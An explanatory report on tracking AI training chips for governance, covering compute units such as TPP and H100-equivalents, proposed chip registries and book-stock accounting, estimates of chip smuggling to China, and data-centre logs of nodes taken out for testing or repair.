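# Tracking the location and use of frontier AI training compute

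## What is tracked, and for whom

Compute tracking means keeping and checking records about the processors that companies use to train AI: where they are, whether they are running or idle, who controls them, and what they are computing. Every operator of a large data centre already keeps some of these records for its own purposes. Governments have taken an interest because computing power (often just "compute"), unlike data and algorithms, comes from physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. Few firms can make these processors, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI* that about 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from one company, TSMC.

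The question became more important in 2026, when staff and executives of AI laboratories called on the industry to pace the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A company or country that agrees to hold back will want to know whether its rivals are holding back too, and their chips are among the few things it could check.

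### From the chip to the training pool

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Several accelerators, often eight, sit in one server, or node, which the management software treats as a unit. A fast network joins many nodes into a cluster so they can work on one job. At any given moment, some nodes are spare, under test or broken. The rest form the training pool, the nodes that the operator currently makes available for training jobs, and a node can leave the pool without being physically moved.

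Frontier training needs many chips because a single chip would take centuries to do the work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is the usual reference for such estimates, performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that rate, one H100 would take about 800 years to reach the EU threshold, while 100,000 of them would take about three days. The compute used to train frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months, according to Ansari.

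The chips also have to exchange data constantly. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. After every step, the groups exchange and average their computed corrections (gradients) before starting the next one. Very large models do not fit on one chip, so chips that hold different parts of the same model must also pass intermediate results to each other within each step. Slow links leave expensive hardware idle, so Nvidia connects the 72 GPUs in its GB200 rack with links that carry 130 terabytes per second in total. Links between buildings can carry less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how Google trained its early Gemini models on "superpods" of 4,096 TPUs in several data centres. Google split each copy of the model across the chips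 within a superpod and used the slower links between superpods only to average gradients. Public estimates of 12 to 19 superpods imply about 49,000 to 78,000 chips.

### Two units of capacity

A bare count of chips misleads, since one new chip may do the work of several old ones. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), brought it in after exporters complained that the previous measure was ambiguous. The bureau, which is the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, repeats the definition in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

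TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of "multiply-accumulate" steps, in which it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the length of the longest input to the multiplication. Exporters add up the results for all processing units on the chip and, if it works at several bit lengths, use the highest value. They ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for sparse tables, in which the chip can skip zeros. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall under the strictest control, as do some with a lower TPP but very high performance density. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so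 its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold.

The other unit, the H100-equivalent, is easier to picture. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, the research organisation Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. Most chips double their speed when the bit length halves, which keeps their TPP about the same, so dividing TPP by 15,824 gives the rough number of H100-equivalents. The table applies this conversion to the TPUv7 and two versions of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, using Blackwell speeds from SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*.

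| Hardware | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 1 |
| TPUv7 | – | about 36,400 | about 2.3 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 2.3 |
| Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack | 2,500 | 40,000 | about 2.5 |
| 100,000 H100s | 98.9 million | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |

Dividing TPP by 15,824 gives the wrong number of H100-equivalents for some recent chips. Nvidia's B300 performs three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8, according to the think tank IFP in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, the B300's TPP is one and a half times as high at 4 bits as at 8. The highest value counts, so the division overstates the chip's H100-equivalents by half.

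Both units are also based on data-sheet speeds, but actual performance depends on memory and communication between chips too. Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips grew by 68.7% a year while their memory bandwidth grew by only 29.6%, so a fast chip may spend much of its time waiting for data. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference (running finished models) that accounts for both memory and communication between chips.

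The last row of the table is a hypothetical site used in calculations from here on. It has 100,000 H100s in 12,500 nodes of eight, on one network and under one operator. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so the whole site would need about 120 megawatts. The site is large but not exceptional. By IFP's count, xAI's Colossus held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (the same processor with more memory) and 30,000 GB200s in June 2025, or roughly 275,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

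### Four questions about one node

Tracking a chip involves four separate questions: where it is, what state it is in (training, spare, under test or in repair), who controls it, and what it computes. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to all four.

Suppose that one node at the hypothetical site starts to return errors during a training run, and the operator takes it out of the training pool. An inspector who can locate its eight chips to within a metre will find them in the same rack as before, but he can't tell from this whether the node is training or under test, because it can do both there. The operator's log lists the node as "under test", but this doesn't show what it is computing, because technicians commonly test such hardware by running training-like jobs on it, and a real job could run under the same label. The log also doesn't show who controls the node. The operator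 may own it and rent it to a cloud company, whose own customer sends in jobs from another continent. Even if the inspector sees the job and recognises it as training, he does not yet know whose model it is.

In practice, too, a chip can be located in one country and controlled from another. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the US government released a rule on 16 November 2026 aimed at companies from China and other restricted countries that use American chips in third countries over the internet. The chips in such an arrangement may all be at the locations listed in their export papers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* likewise distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

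### Who wants the records

An export-control agency wants to know which country a chip is in and who owns it. Whether the chip is training a model or sitting unused matters much less, since the core US rules are based on the performance of a single chip. Ansari points out that these controls depend on abilities they do not provide: checking the end user after the sale, noticing when chips travel on through a third country, and stopping a restricted company from renting chips it is not allowed to buy. The November 2026 rule addresses renting by requiring a licence to export chips to any data centre, or group of linked ones, that will give a company from a restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s, less than one percent of the hypothetical site. Two weeks later Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud firms outside the US to use a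 tool for verifying the identity and location of their chips, for Commerce Department audits (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*). Such a tool is directly relevant to diversion, but it does not show who has logged in to use the chips.

To apply a threshold like the EU's, a domestic regulator needs the developer's name and a running total of the operations used to train a model, possibly over months and at several sites. It needs the chips' location mainly to establish jurisdiction. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a stricter idea, a licence for access to large amounts of compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses a scheme in which developers notify their government before a large run and the compute provider checks that notice before granting access. Cloud companies already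 have much of the underlying data in their billing records, such as chip types and chip-hours. Ansari objects that each provider's records cover only its own business and leave out developers who run their own clusters. By his account, as of April 2026 the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves.

Whether a site crosses a hardware threshold can depend on the numerical precision at which its speed is measured. A US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, asked providers to report clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The hypothetical site falls just short of 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision but reaches nearly twice that at 8-bit precision.

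Parties to an international agreement would face the hardest task, because they want proof that no large training run is hidden. A sample of honest records can't show this, so the count has to be complete. Scher and Thiergart propose to locate the chips, set aside facilities that could not support a large run, and then check the rest, partly by "compute accounting", in which a site shows that its declared and checked workloads account for its available chip-hours. They assume that the cheating party is a well-resourced state. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that a developer can rent capacity in a country outside the scheme, which better hardware security would not prevent. It also notes that location and capacity may themselves reveal strategic secrets, so the parties who need the fullest records may be the least willing to share their own.

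The operator worries about theft and uptime. It wants to know immediately which node has failed, which serial number sits in which slot, and whether a chip sent for repair has come back. It can rely on its own records for this because it doesn't have to convince anyone else. The same data can also serve outsiders. In December 2025 Nvidia was working on optional software to monitor the health of customers' chips, and the internet addresses and timestamps it can collect could also help to locate them, according to the Geo News article *New Nvidia software to help trace AI chips' location*. The operator's records are by far the most detailed, but they are also the ones an outsider has most reason to check against evidence the operator did not produce.

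### Chips or buildings

Keeping a list of large data centres may be simpler than tracking individual chips, because a site that draws 120 megawatts is hard to hide, while a crate of accelerators looks much like other freight. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find an undeclared data centre, including satellite and infrared images, suppliers' documents, and inspections of suspected sites.

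Scher and Thiergart nevertheless argue that an international agreement should track the chips. Their main reason is that someone breaking the agreement could avoid building one large site by spreading 100,000 H100s over 20 sites of 5,000 each and training across them. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and by a 2023 estimate around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts. Newer chips allow even smaller sites, since about 2,000 Blackwell chips, in 28 racks, match 5,000 H100s. Better algorithms do the same. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three every year.

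They add that most data centres have nothing to do with AI. A duty to declare every medium-sized data centre would cover hundreds of irrelevant ones, including some that run classified government networks, and inspectors would still have to go in and look for AI chips. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, where monitors could start counting them.

The strength of this argument depends on whether training spread over many secret sites would work at frontier scale. Google's Gemini runs show that a developer can train across data centres, but Google used its own network and had no need to hide the training. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that a determined state could train covertly across many sites at bearable cost, though they said they based this on a cursory understanding of the literature, and their figure of 30% extra cost is only illustrative.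 Eight months later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* described the growing success of decentralised training as a problem for finding hidden clusters.

Tracking chips from the factory also misses those made before tracking begins, and millions are already in use. Finding them means reconstructing sales and resales or searching in person. A cluster of 5,000 chips is easy to hide because it looks ordinary, and a stray crate is even easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start tracking existing chips early, and they favour watching both construction sites and chips. They concede that watching data centres may be enough for domestic rules, since companies mostly obey the law and have employees who may report violations.

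## Records of manufacture, sale and ownership

Several companies handle an AI chip before it trains anything. Each keeps its own records, and nobody holds the whole set.

The records begin at a foundry, usually one of TSMC's, which prints many copies of a circuit (dies) on a silicon wafer. The foundry knows how many wafers it made and which design company ordered them. A packaging firm then cuts out the dies, mounts them with their memory and tests the result, so it is the first to know how many working chips there are, which can be far fewer than the number of dies. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites reports that TSMC made two to three million dies for the Chinese company Huawei. Each Huawei chip takes two dies and about a quarter of the chips fail in packaging, so the dies were enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million working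 chips.

Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't make them, and it typically sells them to server makers such as Supermicro and Dell. The server makers sell servers to AI laboratories and cloud companies, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. Nvidia, the server maker and the buyer often negotiate large orders together, so Nvidia learns who the buyer is. On a small order, Nvidia may know only the first company in the chain. Customs offices see the declared contents, value and destination of international shipments.

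The data centre where the chips end up has a list of its equipment, but it may only rent out space and power ("colocation"). Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), points out that colocation companies may know little about who ultimately uses the chips. If the owner later sells or scraps the chips, the invoice or the recycler's certificate stays with the parties to that deal.

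US law gives companies little reason to link these records. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, and Grunewald and Fist argue that this rewards firms for knowing as little as possible about where their chips end up.

### Registering chips at the factory

A chip registry would combine the records into one central list of each chip's identity, owner and location. It makes sense to start registering new chips at the factory, because there are so few manufacturers that a registry could collect nearly all the new serial numbers before any buyer has a reason to misreport them.

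Chips already sold are much harder to register, partly because people holding smuggled chips will not declare them. Scher and Thiergart propose that owners declare their existing chips and that inspectors visit to confirm the declarations. Cameras or devices on the chips would then show whether the chips are moved.

Starting a registry early matters because the stock of chips grows quickly. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald estimated that about one million export-controlled chips were outside the US in October 2023, and they planned for ten million. A registry that began then and missed all of the first million would still cover nine-tenths of a stock of ten million.

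Even a complete factory list is reliable only if the factory knows who its customers are. In 2025, US authorities were investigating TSMC over dies it had made for Huawei, which had been under US trade restrictions since 2019. Since 19 November 2026, foundries and packaging firms have needed a US licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the chips' designer is on an approved list or meets set conditions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This rule makes factories check who designed the chips, but a registry would also need them to pass on serial numbers.

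### Proposals for a registry

Yonadav Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on how to verify limits on large training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random and examine saved snapshots of their memory. During training, every chip holds an up-to-date piece of the model, so a snapshot from a single chip can reveal a run. The directory must be nearly complete, because inspectors can't pick a chip that isn't listed. Shavit also warned that as chips and algorithms improve, inspectors would have to examine more chips.

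The registry that Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023 had the narrower aim of catching smuggling to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would record who owns each exported chip, and owners would have to report when they resold, lost or destroyed one. Every two weeks BIS would draw serial numbers at random. The owners would have to show those chips, perhaps by posting them to a nearby US trade office with too little notice to fetch them from China first.

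The number of checks follows from a simple calculation. If smugglers have taken N chips out of a stock of S, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − N/S, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − N/S)^n. To be confident to a degree p of hitting at least one, BIS needs

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 chips out of a stock of one million have been smuggled, BIS would have to check 229 chips to have a 90% chance of detecting it. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 checks a year, or roughly one chip in 2,000. That fraction stays almost the same as the stock grows, but it rises quickly if BIS wants to detect smaller amounts of smuggling. To detect 2,000 smuggled chips, enough Blackwells for one small covert site, BIS would have to check about one chip in 430 each year. CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost about $11 million a year. Most of this is staff,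 so ten times as many checks would add less than $1 million. The sampling calculation assumes that an owner can't produce a convincing substitute for a missing chip.

In 2025 Grunewald and Fist published a leaner version, a duty to notify BIS, which they said the agency could introduce without new legislation or a larger budget. It would apply when more than 100 items change owner or location within three months and the transfer involves a foreign place or company. The previous owner would have to report by the end of the following month. For each item the draft rule asks for:

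- the serial number, meaning the most tamper-resistant identifier that an inspector can read on the device
- the product name and its export-control category
- whether the owner has declared it lost
- the name, address and telephone number of the new owner
- the same details for whoever owns or operates the new location
- the dates on which the transfer starts and ends

These fields cover most of what an entry needs, but the events that would trigger an update leave gaps in both versions.

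| Event | What changes in the entry | 2023 registry | 2025 notification rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Owner | Report | Report, if foreign and above 100 items |
| Move under the same owner | Location | Not mentioned | Report, if foreign and above 100 items |
| Lease or other change of operator, without a move | Operator | Not mentioned | No report |
| Loss | Status | Report | A field for it, but no separate duty to report |
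| Destruction | Status | Report | No report |

The 2025 draft expressly excludes loans and leases. A cloud company could rent its whole stock to a new customer, and the entry would not change as long as the chips stayed in their racks. The threshold also leaves a gap, because the draft's export category includes whole servers. If each server counts as one item, a company could move 100 servers containing 800 chips every three months without reporting it.

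The US introduced a partial reporting requirement in November 2026. US-headquartered companies that receive controlled chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need no licence but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### The book-stock balance

With records of every arrival and departure, an owner or inspector can work out how many chips should be at a site:

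book stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments − scrapped chips

Suppose the hypothetical site with 100,000 H100s receives 3,200 more in a quarter, sells 1,600 and scraps 120. Its book stock is 100,000 + 3,200 − 1,600 − 120 = 101,480. If a physical count finds 101,440, then 40 chips, or five nodes, are unaccounted for. Someone may have sent them for repair without recording it, miscounted a row of racks, or stolen the chips. The inspector can't tell from the balance which of these happened, but knows how many chips to ask about.

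Inventory checks should compare serial numbers as well as totals, because a thief who replaces 40 H100s with 40 older cards leaves the total unchanged. A central registry can also compare records between sites. If one site sold 1,600 chips, records elsewhere should show 1,600 received. If they show only 1,500, the other 100 are in transit, badly recorded or diverted.

Inspectors have long used the same balance for nuclear material. Countries that accept full safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divide their nuclear sites into "material balance areas". For each area, the operator records what comes in and goes out, and periodically measures what is there. The difference between the records and the measurement is called "material unaccounted for", and the country must routinely report it to the IAEA, even when the cause is innocent. Countries report changes in stock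 within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen, which is similar to the deadlines in the 2025 draft for chips.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects, like sealed fuel assemblies, so a count of them should match the records exactly. A plant that processes plutonium in liquid form can't measure it exactly, and some of it sticks to the pipes, so the plant's records and measurements rarely agree. Inspectors have to judge whether the difference is larger than the expected error.

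Servers are harder to identify than plutonium, because an inspector can test plutonium with a radiation detector but often recognises a server by its label. Gregory Allen told a US congressional committee that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines before an inspection.

A chip registry would also need a rule about how large a gap matters. The 40 missing chips are 0.04% of the site's stock. The same percentage of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents would be about 6,000, enough to fill one of the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart worry about.

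### Estimates of smuggling to China

Without a registry, nobody can calculate the worldwide gap between the number of chips on record and the number physically counted, so researchers have estimated it from court cases, press reports and online advertisements. Grunewald and Fist's often-quoted figure of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 is the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

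A Monte Carlo model of chip smuggling draws each uncertain quantity at random many thousands of times and collects the results. Most of the smuggling in the model goes through small dealers, who use shell companies to buy chips from resellers abroad. The model assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. It also gives a 20% chance that chips are smuggled through cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia alongside the dealers. In that case, one to ten of these companies would each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40% to 99% of them.

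The estimate depends most on sales per dealer. Typical values from the two ranges, about 75 dealers each selling 130 chips a month, give 118,000 chips a year, close to the published median. But the news reports collected for the estimate suggest an average of only about 200 chips per dealer per year, which gives 14,000 with 70 dealers. The published estimate uses a higher figure because journalists had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Most of the difference between a low total and a high one depends on how common such orders were.

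As a cross-check, they searched three Chinese websites and found 132 offers of controlled chips. Among sellers who gave a figure for their stock, those selling servers reported an average of about 1,200 chips and those selling single cards about 400, which implies about 100,000 chips in total. They call these data patchy and expect that some of the offers were fake. They also say that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed, so the model probably understates the difficulties.

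Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the period to the end of 2025 and estimates a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median estimates of the number of chips are 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from chips leaving legitimate channels and once from chips on sale in China. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, are fairly close, but the estimates are not independent, because some cases appear in both and Epoch AI took the number of dealers and most of the sales volumes for the China estimate from Grunewald and Fist.

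The estimate from the export side starts from named cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of this: the $2.5 billion of servers that US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting, and 50,000 chips that the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported but Nvidia did not find at its sites. Neither case has been proven in court, and the Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China. To estimate the total, Epoch AI has to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. It uses a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The newer estimate therefore gives better grounds for a minimum than the older one, but its upper end is still mostly a guess.

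### What trade records reveal

Trade and purchasing records can show individual deals rather than a modelled total. For a New York Times investigation, the research group C4ADS searched more than 100,000 Chinese public procurement documents for restricted chips and servers that would contain them. It then examined companies that might be supplying this hardware. Trade records led it to a Vietnamese firm that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that also exported similar equipment.

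C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of much larger contracts. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, also used export data and found six shipments worth $642,060 to two Chinese companies.

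The 50 shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which would buy fewer than 300 H100s at $50,000 each, the price in one large smuggling order. That is tiny compared with the estimates. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly fall short of the true volume, since it counted only chips that the documents named. Such a search also misses smugglers who write "tea" or "toys" on the customs form, as some have told journalists they do. So although the trade records are good evidence that the routes exist, they don't reliably show how much is shipped along them.

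National trade totals can be hard to interpret. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Smuggling could explain the jump, but so could the many data centres Malaysia was building. Company accounts can mislead too. Grunewald and Fist found it suspicious that Singapore made up 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, but Nvidia reports revenue by where it bills customers, which may differ from where it ships the chips.

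### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone exporting US-made AI chips from the country or moving them through it (Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025)). On 12 November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans for a law on imports. Companies would have to disclose who operates a data centre, where it is and how many GPUs they are bringing in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). They would also have to declare their electricity consumption. The minister later said that the requirement would apply only to GPUs under US export controls. The Jakarta Post reported that the government expected to bring its data centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

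Together the two rules would provide most of a national book-stock balance, with receipts from the disclosures and shipments from the permits, but the opening stock is missing. On 1 December Johari told Parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" and said he had asked the US for a list of buyers (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). It is also unclear whether anyone will check the books against a physical count of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* noted that the minister had not said whether operators must give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. Without serial numbers, a data centre could import 1,000 new chips, send them on to China and show an official 1,000 different chips.

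### Shell buyers and moves after delivery

Records can be accurate without showing where chips will end up. The Information uncovered a case, retold by Grunewald and Fist, in which a company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a local shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre. The chips arrived there, stayed for some weeks and then went to China. During those weeks, a registry would have correctly listed a Malaysian owner at a Malaysian address.

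Buyers also lie about who will use the chips. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors in Florida accused two men of creating a fake property company in Tampa as a front for sending Nvidia chips to China. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with misstating where $390 million of servers would end up. Asking the buyer to confirm each transfer would stop a seller from inventing a customer, but the owner of a shell company could still confirm false information.

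A registry would help most after a chip is found somewhere it shouldn't be. Investigators could use the serial number to look up the last recorded owner and everything else that owner had bought, so one discovery could expose years of earlier deals. Smugglers can limit this exposure by buying through shell companies. According to Grunewald and Fist, setting one up online costs a few thousand dollars and takes a few hours or days, but investigating one sometimes takes years, so the last recorded owner may no longer exist by the time investigators look for it.

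A chip that has reached its declared address can be moved again without a sale or an invoice. The only new document may be a customs form, which the smuggler fills in. Malaysia's minister faced this problem in November 2026, when he said that his government had no evidence of illegal re-exports and could not act without the shipping manifests (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Smugglers can also take the servers apart. Grunewald and Fist found Chinese retailers offering banned Nvidia chips in servers by Chinese manufacturers, which suggests that some chips enter China as loose cards or modules. A registry that recorded only the serial numbers of servers would lose track of those chips once they were removed.

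## Operators' logs of chips taken out for testing or repair

Sale and customs records end when a chip reaches a data centre. From then on, the operator's software records which nodes are working, which have failed and what technicians have done to them. Outsiders care about these logs because honest operators do move chips for repair, so a dishonest one could easily use repair as an excuse for moving a chip.

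When a node fails, the cluster's software stops assigning it jobs, tests it and often returns it to service within a day or so. Operators send a part back to the manufacturer in only some of these cases. Software automatically logs events in the rack, but records of parts that leave it depend much more on people filling in forms.

### Testing a machine and testing a model

A new node starts outside the training pool. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Google, technicians assemble the machine and install its software, and it takes jobs only after passing quality assurance. NVIDIA's service manual for the DGX GB200 system (2025) recommends a stress test of the GPUs, main processors, memory and storage before a machine enters production, and again after servicing. The recommended version of the test takes about 20 minutes.

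CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, tests for much longer. It first updates the built-in software of every component, which takes one or two hours per server, and then runs 24 hours of stress tests, according to *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, an unsigned research brief that summarises the company's documentation. Some of these tests are real training workloads, so a node under test can draw power and send traffic much like a node in the training pool.

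Operators also take healthy nodes out of the pool for routine checks. According to the same brief, Meta runs diagnostic tests during maintenance windows and covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. The tests are partly meant to find chips that compute wrong results without raising an error, as about one chip in a thousand may do. On that schedule, the hypothetical site with 100,000 H100s in 12,500 nodes would test roughly 210 to 280 nodes a day, even if none were broken.

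AI companies use the word "testing" both for checking hardware and for evaluating how well a model performs. To test a node, engineers give it a known workload and check its speed and answers, and they can discard the output. A model evaluation needs a healthy node because its results will be used. The scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to nodes) treats an evaluation as an ordinary job, and the node stays available throughout. A record that gives "testing" as the reason for a removal therefore has to make clear that the hardware was being tested. If a node switches from training a model to evaluating or running one, it hasn't been taken out for repair, and only evidence about its workload will show the change.

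### Alarms and removal from scheduling

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how a node leaves the pool when something goes wrong. It covers 11 months and four million jobs on two Meta clusters, one with about 16,000 Nvidia A100s and the other with about 8,000. Both clusters use Slurm, a scheduler that came from scientific supercomputing. Health checks run on every node every five minutes, and more can run before and after each job. Each check tests one aspect of the node and returns success, warning or failure.

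A serious failure makes the scheduler remove the node immediately and restart its jobs elsewhere. On Meta's clusters, these faults count as serious:

- a GPU that the node can't reach
- an error on the links between GPUs, on the connections inside the server (PCIe) or on the cluster's network
- a memory error that the hardware can't correct, or a failed attempt to swap a bad row of memory for a spare one
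- a fault in a storage device, or a missing connection to a file system

After a less serious failure, the node finishes its current job before it leaves service. After either kind of failure, it stays unavailable until it passes every check. If a node stops responding altogether, the checks on it can't report anything, but Slurm detects that the node's regular signal is missing and records a node failure.

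Operators "drain" a node to take it out of service for testing or repair. In Slurm, a draining node accepts no new jobs but finishes the one it has. In Kubernetes, the other common system, "cordoning" a node stops new work from starting there, and draining it also moves the existing work elsewhere. When an administrator drains a Slurm node by hand, they enter a reason, which Slurm stores with the time and their user name. The reason is free text, so an entry might be "GPU error" or "testing", or might not describe the problem at all.

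Many faults lead only to a restart. A program that runs out of memory usually has a bug, and its nodes can be used for another job immediately. When hardware does fail, one bad node stops the whole job because all its nodes work in step. The healthy nodes then restart from the last saved copy of the model. Kokolis and colleagues saw one job on 1,024 GPUs fail and restart 35 times, displacing other jobs 548 times. The scheduler's log must have recorded many interruptions from that job, but they don't mean that hundreds of chips broke.

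Alarm counts are also an unreliable measure of how many chips are broken. A missing file system takes a node out of the pool even though all eight of its GPUs may be working. One fault can also set off several alarms. On the larger Meta cluster, 43% of PCIe errors came with a separate alarm that a GPU had lost its connection to the server. Adding up alarms would count many of these faults twice.

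To keep a large job running, the operator needs to replace faulty nodes quickly. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a pool of standby machines that run self-checks, install the software they will need and enter a low-power sleep. When the system evicts a faulty machine from a job, it wakes a standby and training resumes, while the other machines keep doing the same work. ByteDance sizes the pool on the assumption that each failure usually affects a single machine and is independent of the others.

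An outsider can use the same assumption to judge whether a standby pool is suspiciously large. At the higher of the two failure rates that Kokolis and colleagues measured, the hypothetical site would lose about 81 nodes a day, or 3.4 an hour. If preparing a fresh standby takes an hour, eight standby nodes would be enough in 99% of hours. The operator also needs spares to fill in for nodes during longer repairs, but it would have to explain keeping several hundred nodes in warm standby.

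The server management network provides another automatic record besides the scheduler's log. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes it as a separate network that operators use to reinstall operating systems and to monitor temperature, fan speed and power draw. It connects to a small controller on each server. If the scheduler's log lists a node as broken while the node's controller shows days of heavy power use, the discrepancy needs explaining. A long stress test could be the reason, so comparing the two records is more useful for finding entries to investigate than for resolving them.

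### Diagnosis and repair on site

Once a Google machine is offline, it runs a large set of tests that can take many hours. The main result is whether the machine is healthy. If it isn't, software uses the test data and how the parts connect to identify the parts that are probably at fault. A technician then makes the recommended repair, and the machine runs the tests again. This continues until it passes or has failed so often that the case goes to an expert.

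Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts, and technicians try the cheapest repair first. If they suspect a fault in a main processor, for example, they take the processor out and plug it back in. If that doesn't help, they replace the processor, and after that the motherboard. Wen and colleagues note that reseating one part clears many failures, so many machines return to the pool with the same parts as before.

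An alarm about a GPU often leads to the repair of a different part. When several GPUs in a machine went missing at once, Google's software recommended repairing the PCIe connection in 76.3% of the cases that Wen and colleagues classified. It recommended repairing GPUs in only 8.5%, and the board that holds them in 6.8%. The rest were software problems. An operator that claimed to have sent a GPU away every time its logs showed one missing would have a very different repair history from Google's.

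Some nodes need repair repeatedly. Kokolis and colleagues looked for such "lemon" nodes by counting how often each node had left the scheduler's pool, how many repair tickets it had and how many jobs it had caused to fail. They found 40 across the two clusters. GPUs were the cause in 28.2% of cases, main memory modules in 20.5% and PCIe connections in 15.4%.

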